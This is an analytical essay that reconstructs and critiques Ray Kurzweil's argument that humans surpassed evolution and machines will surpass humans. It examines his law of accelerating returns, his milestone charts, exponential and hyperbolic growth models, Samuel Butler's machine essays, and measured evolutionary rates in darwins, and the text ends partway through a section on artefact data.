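# Evolution's four billion years, the pace of technology, and whether a made intelligence can surpass its makers

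## Kurzweil's argument and the background it needs

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil opens the second chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by asking whether an intelligence can create another intelligence more intelligent than itself. He argues that it can, because it has already happened once. Evolution took billions of years to produce human beings, who then needed only a few thousand years to produce technology that Kurzweil considers comparable to anything in nature. He concludes that people are more intelligent than the process that produced them, and he expects their machines to surpass people in the same way.

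Kurzweil draws premises from biology and the history of technology, and he ends with a forecast about artificial intelligence. To follow his argument, the reader needs a few dates and two concepts, natural selection and cultural evolution.

### Life and technology in dates

| Event | Years ago (rounded) | If the whole span were one year, time before midnight on 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 billion | the full year |
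| First animals | 600 million | 52 days |
| First stone tools | 3.3 million | 7 hours |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 38 minutes |
| Farming | 12,000 | 90 seconds |
| Printing with movable type in Europe | 575 | 4 seconds |
| Electronic computers | 80 | 0.6 seconds |

The last universal common ancestor is the most recent organism from which every living species descends. Other organisms lived before and alongside it, so life itself is older. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact*, put it at about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They used genes that had already duplicated before this ancestor lived. Because the ancestor carried both copies, every later split between lineages appears twice in such a gene's family tree, and the fossils and isotope records that date a split can calibrate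 the tree in both places. Earlier estimates ran from 3.5 to 3.8 billion years, according to the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, in *New paper puts the “last universal common ancestor”* (2024). The new date gives evolution a tenth to a fifth more time than those estimates did, which makes it look slightly slower but otherwise doesn't change Kurzweil's comparison.

The other dates are textbook figures, and researchers still revise some of them. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, Kurzweil dated the first multicellular plants and animals to about 700 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* to perhaps 500,000 years ago. The differences between his dates and the textbook ones hardly matter to an argument that depends on factors of a hundred thousand or more.

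Natural selection explains the biological rows of the table. Organisms of one species differ from one another, some of the differences pass from parent to offspring, and some of those affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. The process involves no foresight. New variants arise from copying errors in DNA, which Kurzweil puts at about one per billion base pairs, whether or not they would be useful. Most do harm or make no difference. A rare helpful one spreads, and the next helpful one then arises in a population that already carries the first, which is how small changes can add up to an eye. Every intermediate form has to survive and breed, so selection cannot easily replace a design with an entirely new one. Kurzweil's example is the slow mammalian neuron. The speed of selection also depends on how fast organisms reproduce.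 In the simplest model, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage in offspring needs about 1,400 generations to spread from 0.1 per cent of a population to 99.9 per cent. That is about 35,000 years for humans, at 25 years a generation, and about two months for bacteria that divide every hour.

Cultural evolution is change in the knowledge, skills and artefacts that people pass on by learning rather than through their genes. Examples include stone tools, farming, printing and computers. A child gets its genes from two parents and keeps them for life, but people can learn from strangers or from books by authors long dead, and can teach an improvement to others the same day. Cultural changes can also be deliberate, unlike mutations. What people learn also accumulates. Kurzweil remarks that other animals may communicate within a small group but build up little shared knowledge, and that none has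 anything comparable to human science, technology and art. So when he compares humans with evolution, he means many people pooling their knowledge over many generations, who can achieve far more than one person alone.

### The six steps

Kurzweil wrote the chapter as continuous prose. Taken apart, the argument runs like this:

1. Evolution is an intelligent process, and it made us.
2. The measure of an intelligence is what it achieves per unit of time.
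3. Evolution took billions of years, so its intelligence quotient is "only infinitesimally greater than zero".
4. Humans have achieved as much as evolution, or more, in thousands of years.
5. So a made intelligence has already exceeded its maker, and this can happen again.
6. Because the pace keeps accelerating, it will happen, and soon.

For step 1 Kurzweil treats DNA as software and evolution as the programmer. Each rung of the DNA ladder holds one of four letters, or two bits, and the human genome comes to about six billion bits. He admires the results but criticizes the workmanship. The code has no documentation, and by the estimates of the time 97 per cent of it produces no protein. The remaining 3 per cent comes to about 23 megabytes, less than the program code of Microsoft Word. Geneticists have since found uses for some of the rest, mainly in switching genes on and off. Kurzweil argues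 that evolution deserves the word "intelligent", citing the designs it has produced and evolutionary algorithms, a technique in which programmers let millions of candidate programs compete and vary inside a computer until good solutions emerge. Whether a process without aims can be intelligent is open to dispute.

Step 2 rests on an appeal to ordinary practice. Most IQ tests have a time limit, and Kurzweil thinks this is right, since a person who finds a large cat overhead on a branch had better work out an escape in a second or two. One can write the idea as a ratio, though he does not. If an intelligence achieves an amount A in a time T, its rating is A/T, and humans compare with evolution as

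(A of humans ÷ A of evolution) × (T of evolution ÷ T of humans).

With 4.2 billion years for evolution and 10,000 for humans, the second factor, the ratio of the two times, is 420,000. So even if we put human achievement very low, at a thousandth of evolution's, people would still have achieved 420 times as much per year. This conclusion requires a single scale of achievement that covers both coral reefs and telephone networks, and Kurzweil doesn't offer one.

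Kurzweil measures the "IQ" of step 3 from a zero of completely arbitrary behaviour, not relative to a population average of 100 as psychologists do, and he puts evolution slightly above zero. He thinks that is enough, given the time available, and compares it with the very slight excess of matter over antimatter that left the universe full of matter. He also concedes that evolution can be smarter than people when it runs fast, citing viruses, whose generations last minutes or hours, and evolutionary algorithms, which speed the process up a million or a billion times. This narrows step 3, because the low score then applies to evolution at the pace it kept on Earth with large, slow-breeding animals, not to variation and selection as a method.

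Kurzweil extends the reasoning of step 5 beyond people and the machines they design. Evolution made human intelligence, and human intelligence is designing intelligent machines. He expects those machines to eventually take over the design of machines more intelligent than themselves.

### Possibility and forecast

Step 5 claims that something is possible, and step 6 that it is coming. They need different support.

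A single case is enough to prove that something is possible. Step 5 depends on showing that evolution and humanity are a case of a maker being surpassed by what it made, and that people relate to their machines roughly as evolution related to people. Rejecting it requires a relevant difference between the two pairs, or a principle that prevents a maker from being surpassed. Step 5 could be true even if machines still fell short of people a thousand years from now.

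The forecast in step 6 can fail simply by the passing of time. Evolution once produced something cleverer than itself, after four billion years, but we can't infer from this how long people will take. The forecast needs evidence about rates, showing that the abilities of machines are growing, that the growth will continue, and that these are the abilities that matter. Kurzweil's support comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for the next, so that progress speeds up exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

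It follows that one can accept either step without the argument for the other. A person might grant that people can build something abler than themselves and expect war, cost or loss of interest to prevent it for centuries. Another might find talk of evolution's IQ meaningless and still expect machines to overtake people, from watching what machines do. (If they did overtake people, step 5 would turn out right about what is possible, but steps 1 to 4 would have contributed nothing to the proof.)

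Kurzweil based the dates in his 1999 book on hardware. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times simpler than the human brain, give or take one or two orders of magnitude, and that their speed was doubling every twelve months. Twenty doublings make a factor of roughly a million, so he expected computers to match the brain's speed and memory by around 2020. This date depends much more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain. An error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate shifts it by less than seven years, while a doubling time of two years would have moved it close to 2040. Kurzweil regards speed and memory as only one ingredient of an intelligent machine, along with methods and knowledge, so brain-sized hardware did not commit him to human-level intelligence in the same year. The publisher of his later work credits his books of 1999 and 2005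 with the prediction that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

### The version of 1990

Kurzweil had first made the argument nine years earlier, on pages 19 to 21 of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), under the title "Evolution as an Intelligent Process". After concluding that no simple definition of intelligence would satisfy most observers, he asked whether evolution might qualify as intelligent. He reached the same verdict as in 1999, with the same wording about an IQ infinitesimally above zero, and for the same reason, that evolution is slow.

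The fourth step, however, is sounder in the earlier book. In 1990 Kurzweil based the superiority of the human brain on the progress people had already made over the last few thousand years. In 1999 he mentions the sophistication of human creations so far, but then says that machines will ultimately exceed human intelligence, and concludes from this that humans "will have vastly beaten evolution". This is circular, because the victory over evolution was supposed to be the precedent that makes superior machines credible, and now it isn't complete until they arrive. Returning to the 1990 wording and counting only what exists would fix the problem. Step 4 would then be a judgement about whether vaccines, aircraft, computers and other human creations equal the living world, and a reader may well hesitate over it.

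Kurzweil's forecast became firmer between the two books. In 1990 he concluded that no theoretical reason prevents the human brain from creating something more intelligent than itself, and he expected this to happen given enough "decades or centuries". He also guessed that between 2020 and 2070 a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing so well in writing that a judge cannot tell it from a person. By 1999 he expected machines to overtake humans "very soon", within the lifetimes of most of his readers. His view of exponential growth had changed as well. In the earlier book he acknowledged that exponential trends do not last for ever, though he thought computers could still become millions of times more powerful. In the later one he argued that only a catastrophe that wiped out the whole evolutionary process could stop its exponential progress. Steps 1 to 5 of his argument were thus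 nearly complete by 1990, and most of what the second book adds belongs to step 6.

### Samuel Butler's machines

Samuel Butler had already compared the pace of machines with that of living things in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It appeared under the name Cellarius on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler traces machines from the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, and finds that they have advanced with "gigantic strides" compared with the "slow progress" of animals and plants. He argues that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for organisms. People, he concludes, are creating their own successors and will "in the course of ages" become the inferior race.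 The one obstacle he sees is that machines cannot yet reproduce without human help, and he ends by recommending the immediate destruction of every machine.

Butler compares rates and extends the trend into a forecast. He does not call natural selection intelligent, score it, or draw any lesson about makers and what they make. In *Erewhon* (1872), the satirical novel where he reused the idea, a fictional author argues that the higher machines are creatures of "the last five minutes", assuming that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years. On the one-year scale of the table, five minutes is about 40,000 years, so the phrase understates how recent the machines are.

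Butler disowned the theory almost at once. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it for fun, to show how plausible a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition. He said his target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by the theologian Joseph Butler. Samuel Butler had a motive for saying so, because some critics had read the chapter as mockery of Darwin, whom he admired. But he put more work into the idea than a joke usually gets. In the preface to a later edition of *Erewhon*, he wrote that he had rewritten and enlarged the 1863 letter in 1865, and that a second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view, had led him to the theory of his *Life and Habit* (1877), which he believed to be "quite sound". The likeness between machines and organisms occupied him for at least fourteen years, whatever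 he thought of machines supplanting people.

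## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the charts behind it

Step 6 of Kurzweil's argument, the forecast that machines will soon overtake people, depends on the pace of change continuing to rise. He expects this because of his law of accelerating returns, which he supports with a mechanism and with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The mechanism, as he states it, produces exponential growth. The charts, taken at face value, show even faster growth, but much of their pattern may come from how people choose milestones.

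### Order, tools and paradigms

The mechanism starts from order, which *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), a short piece for the website Edge, defines as "information that fits a purpose". Kurzweil reaches this definition by ruling out alternatives. A random sequence is unpredictable but carries no information. A string of alternating zeros and ones looks orderly, but it carries no information after the first couple of digits because the rest is predictable. A recording of radiation levels from space does carry information, but a recording twice as long is only more data. Order increases when information serves its purpose better. For organisms, that purpose is survival, and for a program that evolves to trade shares, it is profit. Greater order usually brings greater complexity, but a simple theory that replaces two complicated ones also increases order.

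On Kurzweil's account, evolution speeds up because each stage leaves behind tools that the next one uses. DNA gave life a protected record of designs that worked, so further experiments could build on them. The Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago, settled the basic body plans, and evolution could then work on organs such as the brain. Similarly, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use existing computers to work out many of the details of new ones.

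Progress within a single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, then explosive, then flat as the method nears its limit. Money then moves to alternatives, one of which usually already has a niche. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. Transistors, which were already selling well in portable radios, replaced them. Kurzweil's exponential curve is the sum of many such S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens.

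This is a plausible description of how technologies succeed one another, but "order" has no unit. Survival, profit and chip speed are different purposes with no common measure, so nobody can check the claim that order grows exponentially. Step 2 of the argument lacks a scale for the same reason. In practice, Kurzweil uses quantities he can measure, mainly the price of computation and the time between milestones.

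### How the law changed between 1999 and 2024

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made the law part of a broader "Law of Time and Chaos", which held that the time between important events in a process lengthens as chaos increases and shortens as order increases. He cited the universe after the Big Bang as a process that slows down and evolution as one that speeds up. In a discussion that Partisan Review printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein found this broader law more startling than anything in the book about spiritual machines. If the pace of change depends only on the relation between order and chaos, it doesn't depend on any particular invention. Rothstein added that someone would have to be able to formalize the idea.

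Kurzweil later gave chaos a smaller role. In the same *Information Technology Symposium*, he treated it as one of two resources for evolution. Chaos is the disorder in the environment from which evolution draws new options, and the other resource is the order already achieved. Then, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, he defined the law as growth that is at least double exponential, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. The essay he put on his website on 7 March 2001 combines these ideas. In it, chaos supplies variety but no longer sets the speed of time. The essay lists positive feedback between stages, growing resources, S-curves and paradigm shifts, and applies them to both biological and technological evolution.

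In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) kept all of this and added the milestone charts and a scheme of six epochs, which runs from physics and chemistry through DNA, brains and technology to a universe saturated with intelligence. In this scheme, evolution works by "indirection", using what one epoch produced to create the next. Kurzweil also distinguished the rate of paradigm shifts, which he said doubles every decade, from the power of information technologies, which he said doubles about every year.

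Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the six epochs, but in its introduction he states the law only for information technologies, saying that they get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. This claim is much easier to defend than one about all evolution, because the price and speed of computation can be measured. However, it is less useful for comparing evolution with humanity, which requires a law that covers both.

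### The mechanism as an equation

Rothstein's condition is partly met by a small model of computing in Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power. With constants a and b,

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

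Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. The historical doubling time of computing power had shortened, though, so Kurzweil adds spending, N, and lets it grow exponentially on its own. Then dW/dt = bNV = abNW. The growth rate, abN, now rises exponentially too, and the result is a double exponential. (The formula he prints as the solution has time squared in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. That is a slip in the algebra. His equations do give a double exponential, and so does the separate formula he fits to twentieth-century computers.)

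What the model assumes about feedback matters far more than the constants do. One can write the general case as

dW/dt = kWᵖ,

where p measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is less than 1, because the easy discoveries go first and later ones cost more, growth is slower than any exponential. With p = ½, for example, knowledge ends up growing as the square of time. If p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the one before, and W reaches infinity at a finite date.

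Kurzweil takes p = 1 and calls this conservative, arguing that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But he also says that people put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. If spending rises in proportion to V, rather than independently of it, then p becomes 2 and the model reaches infinity in a finite time. His verbal account is therefore consistent with at least two kinds of growth that lead to very different futures, and the objection that ideas get harder to find implies a third. Only data can show which value of p is right, and it could well differ between technologies.

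### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known prediction from the law is that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil was telling audiences this by the summer of 2000. In the essay he derives the figure from the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he adds that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years. He also recalls a Nobel laureate saying that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that it would require a hundred years' worth of progress, but argued that this would take only 25 years.

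The arithmetic below is a reconstruction. Set the rate of progress at 1 in 2000. After t years it is 2^(t/10). Adding up this rate continuously over a hundred years gives

(10 ÷ ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14.43 × 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years.

That is well short of 20,000. If each year instead counts at the rate reached at the end of its decade, the first decade amounts to 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second to 40, the third to 80, and the tenth to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The first 25 years come to 20 + 40 + (5 × 8) = 100.

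| How one charges each decade | Progress 2000–2025 | Progress 2000–2100 | Progress 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its opening rate | 50 years | 10,230 years | 10 years |
| Continuously | 67 years | 14,800 years | 14 years |
| At its closing rate | 100 years | 20,460 years | 20 years |
| Kurzweil's published figures | 100 years | about 20,000 years | 20 to 25 years |

The closing rate fits so well that Kurzweil probably used it or something equivalent. It overstates the total by about 40 per cent compared with smooth growth, but a slightly shorter doubling time has nearly the same effect. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Jim Fehlinger (2000) worked backwards from the 20,000 and found a smooth curve that reaches 19,420, with a rate that doubles every 9.6 years. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that twenty years of progress would take fourteen years from 2000 and the next twenty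 only seven. Neither method matches these figures exactly. Smooth growth gives about 12½ and 6½ years, and the closing rate gives 10 and 5.

None of this would trouble Kurzweil much, since 14,800 years of progress in a century would still be extraordinary. But the unit describes a position on a curve rather than an amount achieved. Fehlinger noticed that an exponential curve looks the same from every starting point. On his curve, the forty years from 2000 to 2040 contain 237 years of progress at the 2000 rate, but the forty years from 1960 to 2000 also contained 237 years at the 1960 rate, and people who lived through them can judge how much that was. His example is Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door Into Summer*, written in 1956, which has household robots by about 1970. By 2000 there had been more than 300 years of progress at the 1956 rate, and the robots had still not arrived. Fehlinger's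 point holds even if the curve is right. Hopes for technology may grow exponentially too, and then nobody can use the large numbers to predict when a particular hope will come true.

The 14,800 years of progress are also very unevenly spread. If growth is smooth, only about 450 of them, or 3 per cent, fall before 2050. Kurzweil expects machines to be doing most of the inventing by then. He grants that people without enhancement could not keep up with such a pace, but argues that the shift to nonbiological intelligence will let it continue. This forecast is consistent, but it is partly circular as evidence for step 6, because the other 97 per cent of the progress depends on the intelligent machines whose arrival the acceleration was supposed to support. Only the first 3 per cent, which people would have to produce themselves, can count as a reason to expect those machines.

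### The milestone charts

Kurzweil uses the charts in his 2005 book to argue that acceleration began long before computers. The horizontal axis gives how long before the present an event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten, so billions of years and single decades fit on one page. The first chart runs from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion, reptiles, mammals, primates, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture, writing, printing and the telephone to the personal computer. The origin of life comes two billion years before the next event, while the personal computer comes only fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

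Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked events to suit his argument. His second chart combines fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The compilers disagree about dates and about which events are important, so the points form a thick band, but it slopes the same way as the first chart. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled two of the fifteen lists, then grouped events that were the same or closely related into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. These also lie near a line. Kurzweil concludes that the acceleration does not depend on his selection of events.

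Kurzweil didn't produce the line by leaving out inconvenient events, because the fifteen lists, which other people chose, yield it too. The axes don't produce it automatically either. A list of events at equal intervals, say one every ten million years, would give a flat row of points. The charts slope because the listed events crowd together towards the present. All fifteen lists have this pattern, but their agreement doesn't establish whether history has it too or whether people who write short histories share a habit of choosing events this way.

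### Why the line runs to the day of writing

Suppose a list has events at 4 billion, 400 million, 40 million and 4 million years ago, and so on down to 4 years ago. The gaps between them are 3.6 billion years, 360 million, 36 million and so on, each a tenth of the one before. On Kurzweil's axes they form a perfect straight line. If the series continues forever, infinitely many more events fit into the four years between the last listed event and today, so the pace of history appears to become infinite on the date of the list. If someone had compiled a list in 1500 with the same spacing, counting back from that year, the pace would have seemed to become infinite in 1500.

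Such a list need not reflect any acceleration. Suppose something equally important had happened every year for four billion years. A historian with room for ten entries, who wanted to cover the remote past, the middle distance and living memory, might well choose one for each factor of ten in age. Those entries would produce the same straight line.

The effect doesn't need such regular spacing. The seven dates from the timeline in the first section show it too.

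| Event | Years ago | Gap to the next event | Gap as a share of years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 billion | 3.6 billion | 86% |
| First animals | 600 million | 597 million | 99% |
| First stone tools | 3.3 million | 3 million | 91% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 288,000 | 96% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 11,425 | 95% |
| Printing in Europe | 575 | 495 | 86% |
| Electronic computers | 80 | – | – |

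The gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the time since the first event. If the next event is at least twice as recent, the gap is also at least half that time. On an axis covering eight or nine powers of ten, a factor of two takes up only about a third of the distance between one power of ten and the next. Any list that moves towards the present in jumps of a factor of two or more will therefore look like a good straight line, whatever events it contains.

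Compilers have reasons to make such jumps. Older periods left fewer records and fossils, and the lists follow our own ancestry. Kurzweil's chart goes from the primates to the apes, the first hominids, ancestors who walked upright, and then the genus *Homo*. The lists include the emergence of an ape superfamily because it led to humans, but leave out the same amount of change among beetles.

The measured acceleration also depends on how finely a compiler splits events, even when the grouping is honest. One point on Kurzweil's chart covers both eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus) and multicellular organisms, which Modis's chart separates. Modis has a single cluster for nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. The first nuclear reactor dates from 1942, the transistor from 1947 and the double helix from 1953, so separate points would show gaps of five and six years at about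 sixty years before the present, a full factor of ten below the line.

This objection removes most of the charts' value as evidence for the size and shape of the acceleration, and all of their value for predicting a date. It doesn't rule out that history did accelerate, which few people would deny of the last few thousand years compared with the few million before. The older entries couldn't help with the date anyway, because moving the end of the curve from 2005 to 2045 changes the distance to the start of farming by only about 0.3 per cent. The same move changes the distance to the first electronic computers by two thirds, so the date depends on a handful of recent events, whose importance historians have had the least time to judge.

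### Exponential against hyperbolic growth

Even if the line were entirely real, it would show hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. If T is the time remaining until the date on which the events converge, a straight line with the slope of Kurzweil's charts means that the gap to the next event is a fixed share of T, say sT. The rate of events is then 1 ÷ (sT), which doubles each time T halves and becomes infinite at T = 0. With four billion years to go, a doubling takes two billion years, and with a hundred years to go, it takes fifty.

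An exponential looks different on the same axes. If the rate of paradigm shifts had always doubled every decade, a thousand years ago it would have been 2¹⁰⁰ times lower than now, and a single shift would have taken around 10³⁰ times as long, far longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil estimates that a paradigm shift in the year 1000 took a century or two. The two intervals in his chart's caption, two billion years and fourteen years, differ by a factor of about 140 million, or 27 doublings. Spread over four billion years, that is one doubling every 150 million years on average. The doubling time must therefore have shrunk enormously, and a decade can only be a recent value.

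Kurzweil accepts that the doubling time has shrunk, which is why he describes growth as double exponential. But double exponential growth wouldn't produce the charts' straight line either. Its rate becomes nearly steady as you go back in time, so the gaps between events in the remote past would all be about the same length. On the charts, the gaps keep lengthening all the way back to billions of years ago. Of the three kinds of growth, only hyperbolic growth gives a straight line across the whole chart.

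But Kurzweil rejects a hyperbola. He writes in 2005 that growth rates will remain finite, though so high that the change will look like a rupture to unenhanced people. In 2024 he repeats that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and that exponential growth does not lead to infinity. He is surely right that nothing real becomes infinite. But if the hyperbola holds only until some limit interrupts it, as a defender could say, the chart no longer supports a forecast of continued acceleration, since the interruption might come at any point.

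The difference matters because combining the doubling time in Kurzweil's text with the shape of his charts gives a forecast that has already failed. Suppose that progress was on a hyperbola in 2000 and that its next doubling was going to take ten years. The following doubling would take five years, the one after that two and a half, and the whole infinite series would take twenty, which puts the singularity in 2020. An exponential with the same doubling time in 2000 would have reached four times the original rate by 2020 and would have no special date. Kurzweil's own date of 2045 for the Singularity comes from projections of computing power, not from the line of milestones.

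### Whether open evolution levels off

Another objection is that the acceleration, though real so far, will end, as the growth of rabbits in a new habitat ends when they run out of food. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent was among those who questioned Kurzweil at the 2000 symposium. According to Partisan Review, someone there also remarked that historians know an older version of the law as "Adams's Law of Acceleration", after Henry Adams. Adams had explained the acceleration much as Kurzweil does, by arguing that the more people know, the easier they find the next step.

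In his reply to Stent in the *Information Technology Symposium*, Kurzweil distinguishes between closed and open evolution. When programmers simulate evolution, progress accelerates and then levels off. Kurzweil attributes this to the limited amount of chaos in the simulation, which has fixed parameters, a fixed amount of data and a machine of a certain size. He argues that evolution on Earth is open and can keep accelerating because it can draw on all the disorder around it, and that a civilization that spreads beyond the Earth can draw on more. However, he allowed at the symposium that intelligence might one day saturate the matter and energy available to it, and in the 2001 essay he expects physical limits to become significant within a couple of centuries, though not in this century.

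The reply addresses only one reason growth might stop, a shortage of variety. Rabbits don't stop multiplying for lack of mutations, and research programmes can run short of money, energy or easy problems while the world around them stays chaotic. Kurzweil's own history includes a counterexample in biological evolution, which was as open as any process could be and which he calls the quintessential evolutionary process. Yet he also says that the pace eventually became too fast for evolution through DNA and passed to human technology. Biology therefore reached the top of its S-curve despite its openness, and the acceleration continued only because technology happened to be there to succeed it.

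For step 6, the law therefore requires a new paradigm to be ready each time an old one fails. Kurzweil's best evidence is that this had happened at least four times in computing by 2001, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Four successes in one industry are a fair reason to expect a fifth there, but a much weaker reason to expect one in every other field or to treat the succession as a law that also governed the first four billion years of evolution.

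## Measured rates of biological, cultural and technological change

In step 4 of his argument, Kurzweil claims that people have done as much in thousands of years as evolution did in billions, and in step 6 he adds that the pace is still rising. Researchers have tested parts of both claims. On the one scale that biologists and archaeologists share, human artefacts change faster than animals, but only by a factor of about 1.5 over a year and about 6 over a thousand years. In Kurzweil's comparison, evolution took several hundred thousand times as long as people did. Whether technology is still speeding up depends on what is measured. The price of computing has fallen more slowly than he predicted, while AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than they did before.

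### The darwin

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane introduced the darwin in 1949 to compare how fast traits such as body length or tooth height evolve. The formula is

rate = ln(x₂ ÷ x₁) ÷ Δt,

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of the trait at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. A trait that grows by a factor of e, about 2.718, in a million years has changed at one darwin. Because of the logarithm only proportions count, so a mouse and an elephant that both grow by a tenth in the same time have the same rate.

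Memorial University's *Quantification of evolutionary change* gives the example of the braincase in the genus *Homo*, which grew from 850 to 1,330 cubic centimetres in a million years. The ratio is 1.565 and its natural logarithm is 0.448, so the rate is about 0.45 darwins. Horse teeth, which grew taller as grasslands evolved, changed at 0.04 to 1 darwin over 55 million years.

If arrowheads get 2 per cent longer in a single year, their rate of change is ln(1.02) ÷ 0.000001, or about 19,800 darwins, some 44,000 times the rate of the braincase. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is worthless because arrowheads can't keep growing that fast. After a thousand years at that rate, a five-centimetre arrowhead would be longer than the diameter of the Earth. Real arrowheads get longer for a while and then shorter again, and animals do much the same.

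### Why short intervals give high rates

In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed that measured rates of evolution are higher over shorter intervals. He collected rates from laboratory populations, living animals and fossils, over intervals that spanned seven powers of ten. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (2021), by Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, recounts his work and describes the same pattern in the rates at which DNA changes and new species form.

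How steeply an average rate falls over longer intervals depends on how the changes add up. If the total change after time t is proportional to tⁿ, then the average rate, the total divided by t, is proportional to tⁿ⁻¹.

| How the trait behaves | n | Rate over an interval 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going in one direction at a steady pace | 1 | the same |
| Wanders at random | ½ | a tenth |
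| Fluctuates within fixed limits | 0 | a hundredth |

A measured rate of change is higher over longer intervals only if the change itself speeds up. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, suspect that such acceleration seldom lasts, because self-reinforcing processes soon reach equilibrium. When they reanalysed six well-known data sets, variation in interval length accounted for over 99 per cent of the relation between rate and time.

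Change in fossils may fit different rows of the table on different time scales. According to *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and on longer scales change resembles a random walk. De Lisle and Svensson looked for breaks between such modes but found no strong support for them.

Measurement error produces a decline even where nothing evolves. Suppose that the shells of a snail species never change, but two samples differ by 2 per cent because of which snails the collector happened to pick up. If the samples are a year apart, the rate comes out at about 20,000 darwins. With a thousand years between them it is 20, and with a million years it is 0.02. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that errors of this kind cause nearly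 all of the pattern. They fitted five data sets with the equation

rate = h/t + mt + b.

Here b is a constant underlying rate, mt is a part that changes steadily with the interval, and h/t is a fixed error divided by the length of the interval. They then shuffled the amounts of change at random among the intervals, so a water flea's change over one summer could be paired with the 98 million years that separate two dinosaurs. In their largest data set, 5,886 observations of body size, the equation explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in rates. When they fitted it to the shuffled data, it still explained 85.6 per cent of the variation in the real rates.

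Biologists disagree about whether error is the main reason measured rates decline over longer intervals. Harmon and colleagues cite earlier randomization tests that found a steeper decline than error would produce, and De Lisle and Svensson found a decline in simulated populations that drift at a constant rate. Whichever explanation is right, a rate is of little use for comparing evolution with culture without the interval over which it was measured.

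A real acceleration in evolution would also make the most recent rates the fastest. Harmon and colleagues are sceptical of this explanation, because short intervals deep in the fossil record give high rates too. Comparing rates over intervals of equal length is a fairer test. O'Meara and Beaulieu mention a study of bird extinctions that averaged rates over 100-year windows and found that the present rate was not the highest.

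All this makes recent change look faster, because researchers can date the recent past more finely. An archaeologist may know the age of a clay pipe to within a few decades, and that of a stone tool only to within a thousand years. Rates for pipes then cover short intervals and come out high. Rates for stone tools cover long ones and come out low, even if both kinds of object changed in the same way, and anyone who plots them by date will see history accelerate. (The milestone charts have a similar weakness, since their pace is one event divided by a gap that shrinks towards the present.)

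### Arrowheads and pots against animals

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured how fast artefacts changed, in darwins, and corrected for the time interval over which each rate was measured. He compared 573 rates from the archaeological literature with 503 rates for animals from earlier compilations. The artefacts, most of them from North America, include stone points, cooking pots, pit houses, clay pipe stems and window glass. Each rate describes a single dimension, such as the width of a point or the thickness of a pot. Perreault excluded animals in laboratories and in places that people had disturbed. For the artefacts, he tried to use only sequences that the original researchers attributed to one continuous population.

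Before any correction, rates of change averaged 4,709 darwins for the artefacts and 3,187 for the animals, and the two sets of rates overlapped widely. The fastest rate, 614,969 darwins, was for iron and steel projectile points from Saskatchewan, and was about twice the fastest rate for an animal.

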